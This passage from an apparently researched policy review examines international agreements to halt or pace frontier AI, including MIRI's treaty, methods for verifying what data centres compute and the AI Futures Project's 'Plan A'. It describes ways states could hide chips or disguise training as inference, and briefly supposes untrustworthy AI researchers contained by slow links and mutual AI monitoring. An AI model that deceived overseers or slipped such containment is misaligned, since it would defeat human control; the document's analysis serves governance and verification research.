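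Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. If a state outside the agreement begins building a large data centre, he reasons, members should be able to respond before it catches up, and the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. He also argues that a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. MIRI is more worried that one withdrawal would set off a race among the other members. Finke's terms would probably attract more signatures, while MIRI's would give more protection if states obeyed them.

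The agreement has no end date. The authors suggest it might end once AI safety research has a record of success over years and experts broadly agree that its methods work. None of the eight arms control and environmental agreements that Finke examined set conditions for its own end. He warns that companies would work to satisfy any such conditions whether or not the danger had passed, and that governments might not accept an expert panel's verdict. He would instead fix an initial period and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions before that period expired.

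### Objections and replies

MIRI concedes the most obvious objection, that no government is ready to sign. In mid-2025 it judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough. It argues that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and it outlines a gradual path that begins with hotlines and confidential reports on powerful systems and adds binding limits later. This assumes that leaders who study the question will come to share MIRI's view, but many experts who have studied it do not.

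The sums at stake make agreement harder. Scher compared the treaty with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing sales with a company's market value exaggerates the gap, but it is still large. Scher also sees an advantage over nuclear arms control. He argues that a bomb gives its owner power over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, so a state that understood this would have no reason to cheat. This argument applies only to governments that expect to lose control of the system, because a government that expects to keep control has more reason to cheat than any nuclear state has had.

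Another objection is that the world would lose the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful capabilities, costs investors money and surrenders the American lead. They point out that people could keep using existing models, and that the plan makes exceptions for medicine and other specific uses. This would preserve much of what people have now, but not the scientific and economic gains that supporters of AI expect from more capable general models. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify the loss. But that depends more on how much the agreement would reduce the risk, given that states might cheat or leave.

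Scher likens waiting until the danger is clearer, as some people would prefer, to driving towards a cliff in fog, because developers may notice the dangerous level only after passing it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. During the delay, chips also spread, and states may start building secret facilities. This is a good argument for preparing early, but on its own it is not enough to justify a halt now, because it would have applied equally at any earlier point in the history of AI.

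Others favour a shorter pause in which AI systems would do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI disbanded its team working on this, but Anthropic still pursues it. The authors think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too little. They argue that AI systems weak enough to be safe may fail to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be untrustworthy. Nobody has shown whether there is a level of capability that is both safe and sufficient. The agreement would largely prevent anyone from finding out, because researchers could use existing models but nobody could train more capable ones.

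The objection that such controls could help authoritarian governments comes up again with a later proposal (see "Plan A, a US and Chinese deal on monitored data centres").

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations will fail as training gets cheaper, and will concentrate power in those organisations in the meantime. A society that depends on such controls may be badly prepared when they fail. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For example, governments and companies would use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, and would strengthen the other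 defences a misused model would have to overcome.

Scher and colleagues favour such defences but don't think they are enough. They say attack may be much cheaper than defence in some fields, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the better tools for a time. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

Both sides accept that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls on training cannot last, while MIRI concludes that governments must also restrict research. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, resilience seems the sounder basis, since published models cannot be recalled and defences work whoever the attacker is. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that could overcome every defence at once. Narayanan and Kapoor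 doubt that anyone will build such a system in the way MIRI fears, and if they are right, the treaty would impose enormous burdens to prevent something that was not going to happen.

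## How compliance in data centres would be checked

Belfield's proposed agency and MIRI's proposed treaty both depend on one government being able to learn what another is doing with its AI chips. Inspectors would have to find the chips, confirm that there are no undeclared sites, and establish what the chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government could cheat by defeating any one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

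A RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. It concludes that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check everything by itself. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It warns that states could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

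### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, recommends following chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Few factories make the chips, whereas a developer might spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors would compare the makers' production figures with the owners' declarations, count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none left. This could start at once if governments let the inspectors in. How quickly a chip answers servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted the secret key stored in the chip could fake its answers.

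Some of the records already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would be about 30 times the number needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, though nobody suggests that one owner has them all. (For another estimate of hidden chips, see "Plan A, a US and Chinese deal on monitored data centres".)

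Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already control new chips, if necessary by halting production. Chips already sold are harder to control.

Cloud companies' customer records would help show who uses the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. They could warn a regulator when a customer's total use approached a threshold, without reading the customer's data. But a customer could split its work among several providers or countries, so someone would have to combine the records.

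*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by video, auditing how much capacity cloud companies give each customer, and comparing declared uses with the customer's line of business. An AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing power for weather simulations, an example from Baker and colleagues, would warrant an on-site inspection. The United States could try these checks on exported chips before any treaty depended on them.

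### Confirming that there are no other sites

Larger undeclared data centres are easier to detect. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 would fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his test sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

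Electricity records are less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check if utilities cooperated. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW, but the smaller ones would be hard to identify from their electricity use because millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

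These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods.

A secret project of that size would also need many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini 1,254, without counting the builders and suppliers of the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. These measures could begin quickly because they need no new technology. A government could respond by keeping its team small and closely watched, which may become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. OpenAI's and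 Anthropic's leaders have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

The studies disagree about how far to rely on human sources. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence make up half of RAND's six layers, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. The nuclear record partly supports both views. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but it did not learn of Iraq's enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

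An informer's tip or satellite images could lead to a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and finding racks of undeclared chips there would confirm a violation. If the government refused entry, the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear agreements do. Inspectors cannot search every warehouse in a country, so challenge inspections depend on good leads. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction and compare them with the plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check that no hidden rooms are being built.

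### Establishing what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The most direct solution would be for the chips to keep their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result. Nvidia already offers a version of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

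The chips' security features are probably not secure enough to use against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

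Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to the chips already in use. A network tap would record a sample of the data passing between servers, which inspectors could compare with the work the owner had declared. To protect secrets, the device could keep only a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that matches no other data and doesn't reveal the original. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device. Tapping every link between chips would be harder, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

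The fingerprints would let inspectors check a sample of the declared work by running it again:

1. The owner declares each job and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.
2. The tap or the chip makes fingerprints while the job is running.
3. Inspectors choose random stretches of the job, and the owner sends the files to a data centre that both sides trust.
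4. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, repeat the chosen stretches and compare the results.
5. Ideally, only a verdict of "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

A modest sample can catch a large lie. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors repeat n of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the stretches of computation in a data centre's records are false, checking 60 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of selecting at least one false stretch. They must still recognise it as false when they repeat the computation, which can be difficult because two honest runs may differ slightly. An owner may also be able to fabricate a plausible record of work the chips never did, and inspectors would need further tests to detect that.

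Re-running can show that a declaration is true but not that it is complete. Inspectors would also have to account for all the available chip time:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

Power meters would help show whether the chips had done more work than the declared jobs required. At a site with 10,000 H100s and a 5% margin of error, up to 1.08 million chip-hours could go unexplained over 90 days, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak. That is less than 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but above the ceiling in MIRI's treaty, so the same meters could be adequate for Belfield's rules but not for MIRI's.

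| Method | What it would check | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Number and location of chips | Usable now if governments allow access |
| Production and customer records | Who has the chips and who rents them | Partly available, spread among many companies |
| Satellite images | Undeclared sites | In use, but weak below about 10 MW |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Established in other fields |
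| Confidential computing | The code and data a chip used | On sale, probably not secure against a state |
| Power readings | Whether chips are training a model | Experiments on single chips and simulations |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Designs |
| Re-running declared work | Whether declarations are true | Methods published; the trusted data centre is only a design |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Use at hidden sites | Designs |

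### Telling training from permitted use

MIRI's treaty would let companies keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training is especially easy to recognise when the program updates the model's weights.

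If the classifier made errors at the same rate in a country with a million chips, it would misclassify about 30,000 of them at any moment, nearly enough chips to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Repeated readings would reduce random errors, but not those an operator caused deliberately. Gargiulo also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, but describes these tests as only an initial look at what a determined operator could do.

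*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives more attention to disguised training. Of the 93 training programs in its data, 59 imitated inference or ordinary computing. But its classifier uses the chip's own performance readings, and Gargiulo warns that an operator could falsify these. A meter outside a whole data centre would be harder to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for such a meter, but tests it on simulated power use because real data were not available.

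Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. If a model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, sending one full update over a link of one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of updates. The same link could still carry the text of thousands of conversations. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably limit connections in this way with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing the owner's code. This is one of the most promising technical ideas, although training methods that exchange data less often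 would weaken it.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models after their initial training, a model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts the model's weights according to the results. Much of that work is inference. Baker and colleagues conclude that sorting work into broad types can support other checks but cannot verify compliance with a rule against one particular kind of training. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that a site pause.

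### Trade and military secrets

To check a training run thoroughly, inspectors would need the model's weights, code and data, which a rival would most want to steal. The owner might also suspect that a network tap installed for monitoring contained spying or sabotage functions, while the inspectors might suspect that the owner had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues propose simple monitoring devices with published designs. Both sides would examine a random sample of the devices and take them apart.

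The trusted data centre would need similar precautions. In one arrangement, the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the owner of the secrets guards the exits and controls all outside communication. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral site that the parties build and secure together. That site would have to resist the world's best intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

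AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting, since they could examine secret files, give a short answer and then have their memories wiped. It is unclear whether they would be reliable enough, and the parties to a treaty based on distrust of AI might reasonably hesitate to let an AI system enforce it.

Military computing would be harder still to check. If a treaty exempted it, a government could move forbidden training to a military site, but few armed forces would willingly let in a rival's inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume that even very sensitive work may need checking. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from secret military equipment, and suggest research into monitored data centres in containers that armed forces could move to undisclosed places. Declaring a data centre's location would also give an enemy a target. This need not prevent an agreement, since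 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of weapon sites under START I.

### Training spread over many sites

If developers could train one model across many small data centres, inspectors would have to monitor sites that are now too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading a run over many sites will reduce efficiency only slightly, so their scheme covers small data centres too. Baker and colleagues think tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers would still work, because a scattered project needs as many chips as a concentrated one and probably more accomplices.

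Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs spread over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs, though they were growing faster. A thousandth of Grok 4's training would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ but already half of MIRI's ceiling. A government could probably manage larger runs than those Epoch counted, because it could connect a few medium-sized sites with fast private lines.

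### How many years, and how much money

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices that sit outside the chips might take as little as several months to build. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock of chips.

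Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research. They expect one of them, a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips, to take less than two years to design and test. But they also think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. This conflicts less with the Oxford estimate than it seems to, because Scher and Thiergart would make up for missing technology by giving inspectors much more access, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect secrets. How soon verification is possible therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept, and they may accept more if they are frightened.

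Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, because inspectors can have the power cut if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. The eight proposals for international agreements that they compared focus mostly on these sites and less on finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden sites the part most likely to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

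The studies agree that verification is possible with enough work, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher to both the Oxford study and MIRI's survey. Koopmanschap and Barten build on all three.

Costs are even less certain than dates. Precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one device per rack would be much cheaper but leave a larger margin of error. Research budgets have been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware.

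### The case for paying for it now

In 2026 IFP recommended that the United States fund verification whether or not it ever signs a treaty. IFP was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not endorse a slowdown now and warns that one could delay new medicines and economic growth. But it argues that if a serious danger appeared before verification was ready, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or close data centres altogether, whereas better tools would let them limit only the most dangerous work.

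By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with the industry. The consortium would provide test equipment, since a single rack can cost over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes can cost tens of millions. It would also run contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. Later it would coordinate the construction of a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile improve their search for undeclared sites, because monitoring devices can't be installed in data centres that nobody has found.

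Opponents of a treaty may fear that working verification tools would make one more likely, or that governments would misuse the tools. Baker and colleagues also worry about misuse, and propose that several parties approve any enforcement through the chips. Even without a treaty, companies could use the tools to prove to one another that they were following a costly security rule, and governments could check how buyers used exported chips. The research would cost little compared with the data centres it might keep open, and would not oblige anyone to sign a treaty. The institute cites Project Vela as a precedent. This American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests began in 1959, four years before the two countries agreed to stop testing above ground.

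## Plan A, a US and Chinese deal on monitored data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to design an agreement based on this kind of monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, which became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, companies would have built superintelligence by 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

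The scenario runs year by year, with supplements on topics such as verification, covert projects and economics. In it, American leaders always choose well, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when doing so benefits them. According to Lawfare, the group calls its method "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go in practice.

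Plan A would let companies train better models every year in data centres that the US and Chinese governments can both inspect, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop the training of larger models.

### The terms of the deal

The turning point comes in 2028 or 2029. American officials have concluded that AI is slipping out of their control, but they fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. The president therefore offers Beijing a joint system of regulation, on terms meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains most of the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

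1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and factories such as TSMC and China's SMIC, may ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they do.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
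3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable any model may be, and raise it at the same time and at the same rate.
5. Each gets the means to put the other's newer data centres out of action if the deal collapses.

Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, whereas Harack and colleagues thought five years of serious effort would be necessary. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he has recommended grants to organisations working on the equipment. The cost looks manageable, at less than $10 billion for the first batch of hardware and perhaps an extra 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

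Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training models and selling access to them. They would have to publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, but not the finished weights or their customers' conversations. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see whether it was doing so. Within a year or two, most major countries would join in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

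The ceiling rises quickly from the early 2030s, then stops for some years in the middle of the decade at AI systems about as able as the best human experts. Governments and companies then set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people can trust. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in ten years, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years.

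Nobody would yet know whether these AI systems were honest, so the plan relies on the data centre to contain them. Guards search people for storage devices, AI systems from rival companies monitor one another, and network links are so slow that a model's weights would take decades to leak out. Such slow links would make it hard to serve customers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. For a leak to take 20 years, the link could carry only about three kilobytes a second, enough text for perhaps ten conversations at once. A research site could work within this limit, but a site serving millions of people would need other ways to stop theft, such as telling ordinary text from stolen weights.

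The plan limits economic growth as well, because an economy run by AI could upset the balance of power. Suppose that the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years the ratio between them would have changed by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

The scenario therefore uses tradable permits for computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year, and confines the fastest growth to monitored economic zones. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live well on a dividend from the AI economy. Mainstream economists mostly forecast much slower growth, of around 3% a year. If they are right, there would be much less wealth with which to win people over to the deal.

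### Destroying data centres without a war

If an agreement that lets computing power grow broke down, the AI race that followed would be faster than the one it had postponed. A freeze does not have this problem. Kokotajlo expects the world to have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power after some years of the deal. AI research that would have taken 100 days at the start might then take between one and ten days.

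Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* develops this objection. It concerns an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A shortage of chips might prevent such a loop today. If so, the risk of extinction without a deal could be moderate, say 10%, and a stockpile of idle or restricted chips could cause the explosion that the deal was meant to prevent.

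The project's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The newer American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. New American data centres would also be built in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and new Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of American forces. Either government could then destroy the other's chips without bombing the other's territory, leaving both roughly where they were before the deal.

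Chips that need a rival's permission to run do not exist yet. Alexander concedes in a later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that they may not be ready in time, so cruder switches would have to do at first. The choice of countries has also drawn some mockery. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states with their own interests. Their governments would be agreeing to host data centres that could become targets. Friedman expects them, and the countries that supply chips and equipment, to bargain hard over exemptions, security guarantees and shares of the profit.

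### What the hidden chips could do

The missing 1.5% matters because, under the plan, each government has to assume that the other has hidden as many chips as it could and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI they can support. The project calculates that such a programme would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The open programmes must produce AI systems that people can trust before then.

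According to a supplement to the scenario, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project's median estimate of the hidden computing power was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. If China could connect that many chips and run them at 40% of their peak performance, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten days.

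Alexander wrongly takes the estimate as reassurance that the US would be monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips. The supplement's percentages refer to the world's chips, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power today. If it still had a tenth when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's. The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic beside Koopmanschap and Barten's count, which left about 5% of leading chips unaccounted for, although they lacked a government's powers.

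How long the hidden chips stay harmless depends mostly on algorithmic progress. Take a secret programme that would need a thousand times more computing power than it has, and that can buy no more chips. If algorithms became r times as efficient every year, the programme would close the gap in

log 1,000 ÷ log r

years. That is 17 years at a rate of 1.5, ten years at a rate of two, and a little over six at the threefold rate that MIRI assumes. (The gap of a thousand is only an illustration.) A limit of more than ten years therefore requires governments to slow the progress of algorithms a good deal.

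Plan A gets most of its gains from more chips and tries to suppress better methods, because research can leak into secret programmes and chips do not. But the plan also makes companies publish their research, including anything a secret programme could use. The project expected publication to discourage companies from looking for new methods, since competitors would get them too. Critics replied that the company which publishes first still gains, and that researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has since accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulators rather than transparency.

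One alternative would restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. Its supporters think it could gain 15 to 30 years. It would leave a smaller stockpile of chips, and the project agrees that governments could enforce it more easily, but the open programmes could no longer extend their lead over a secret one by adding chips. Both versions have to trade off the danger of a large stockpile against the danger of a secret rival.

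Two other considerations suggest a similar limit of a decade or two. Arms control agreements break down over time. Russia, for example, suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Better chips and methods would also eventually make Plan A's inspections ineffective, as they would MIRI's cap.

80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of governments adopting Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends the plan because he thinks every other course is worse.

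### Is it a surveillance state?

Many readers called the plan Orwellian. Alexander answers that its rules on chips resemble those the United States already applies to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories must register with the government and admit inspectors. Pharmacies must do the same and show that they are secure against theft. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and the country has not become a dictatorship. He thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

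Ordinary computers would stay outside the rules, at least at first. The project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do in secret. If production of consumer devices approached about twice its current level, the plan would cap and tax it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would approach that level in the mid-2030s.

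Alexander concedes that the plan has drawbacks. AI chips would become perhaps a few percent more expensive, though their price for a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. The industry, now about average among American industries for strictness of regulation, would rise to roughly the 95th percentile, according to a chip expert he consulted. His own estimate was lower. Buyers of phones and laptops might pay a tax for a time. He counts the ban on open models, discussed below, as a real loss of freedom.

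He also argues that much of this is already happening without protest. According to Alexander, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify their customers and their customers' customers, and to certify that the chips are physically secure. AI companies already read some private conversations. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February, OpenAI admitted that about a dozen of its employees had earlier debated whether to report his account to the police.

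The medicine comparison works well for factories and warehouses, but it is less comforting about users, because the drug system also tracks individuals. Under American rules, pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The more careful critics of Plan A worry about this kind of tracking. If people come to use AI for their business, their politics and their private troubles, nearly everything they do will pass through a few kinds of licensed building where governments have tapped the cables.

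The plan offers some privacy protection through "zero data retention", meaning that the company running a model keeps no record of what its users write. But only a small part of the world's computing power would come with that guarantee in full. According to one critic, the limits are 100,000 H100-equivalents with full protection, up to 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with none. The same critic notes that a government could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else, since no threat of destruction backs those rules.

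The American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies, as some defenders point out in reply, but it normally has to ask a company for particular records and give a reason. Direct access to the hardware would remove the company from the process.

A member of the project gave the better answer that surveillance would probably be worse without the deal. If one or two companies won the race, they and their government could watch everybody, and the public would have no foreign competitor to turn to and would know little about how the models worked. Under Plan A, the project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Users who distrusted one government could look for a provider under another. The project member added that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use.

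A deeper form of the objection is that, for any scheme that spreads power widely, the governments in charge will prefer an otherwise identical scheme in which they keep the power for themselves. China, for example, would have little reason to insist on privacy for users. The project replies that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than one dictator.

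MIRI gives a similar answer about its own treaty. It concedes that the treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course carries more of that risk. Both answers are fairly convincing if the alternative to the controls is an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. They have little force for someone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to spread slowly and doubts that anybody will win such a race, because the controls would then add a new danger with no benefit to offset it.

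### The ban on open-weight models

After 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anybody can run them. Nobody would search people's computers for existing ones. The reason for the ban is that a company can make its own model refuse to help build a weapon, and can withdraw it if the refusals fail, but users can strip these safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

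Alexander suggests that open models may soon disappear even without the ban. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may be less willing to give away a model that costs $10 billion. Most open models are Chinese, and Beijing may restrict them first. This is plausible, but it also makes the ban less necessary.

The plan offers open research in place of open weights. Any company with enough chips could use the published methods to build a comparable model, so no single government could decide what all models may say. Alexander is less confident about this than the project is. A government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens from using their models, and in practice companies obey such orders from Washington.

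Open research also doesn't replace everything that open weights provide. A medium-sized firm can run an open model on its own servers without showing its data to anyone, but a published training recipe that takes billions of dollars to follow wouldn't help it. Defenders of open models compare this privacy with strong encryption. Few people choose encryption deliberately, they argue, but it protects everyone a little because its users don't stand out and others can switch to it when they need to.

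The project seems willing to drop the ban. The member who answered critics said that the plan would still be better than the alternatives without it. The member expected that terrorists would then probably use open models to engineer a pandemic eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst. This concession, made in passing, suggests that the ban has more to do with biological weapons than with making the US and Chinese deal work.

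### Who decides that somebody has cheated

Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China would monitor each other, but gives much less detail on how they would settle disagreements over what they saw. A training practice becomes forbidden when most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. A critic on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, objects that this is hardly a procedure. Governments usually sign agreements to replace threats with rules, as members of the World Trade Organization did with its system for disputes. Under Plan A, the United States and China would argue, and if they failed to agree, one could cripple the other's economy. A formal procedure would be difficult to add, because neither country is likely to accept a tiebreaking vote that might go against it.

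Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over the plan because a missile launch shows up on radar, and each side knows that the other can see it. A forbidden advance in AI would give no such signal. The evidence would be test results or an odd pattern of chip use, and experts would disagree about what it meant.

The threat may also be unequal. If half of American output depended on the monitored data centres and only a quarter of China's did, Beijing might gain from destroying both, regardless of what was happening in AI research. American negotiators would foresee this. Chinese negotiators might worry that an unstable president could order the destruction. Friedman argues more generally that mutual vulnerability does not necessarily make two countries more cautious.

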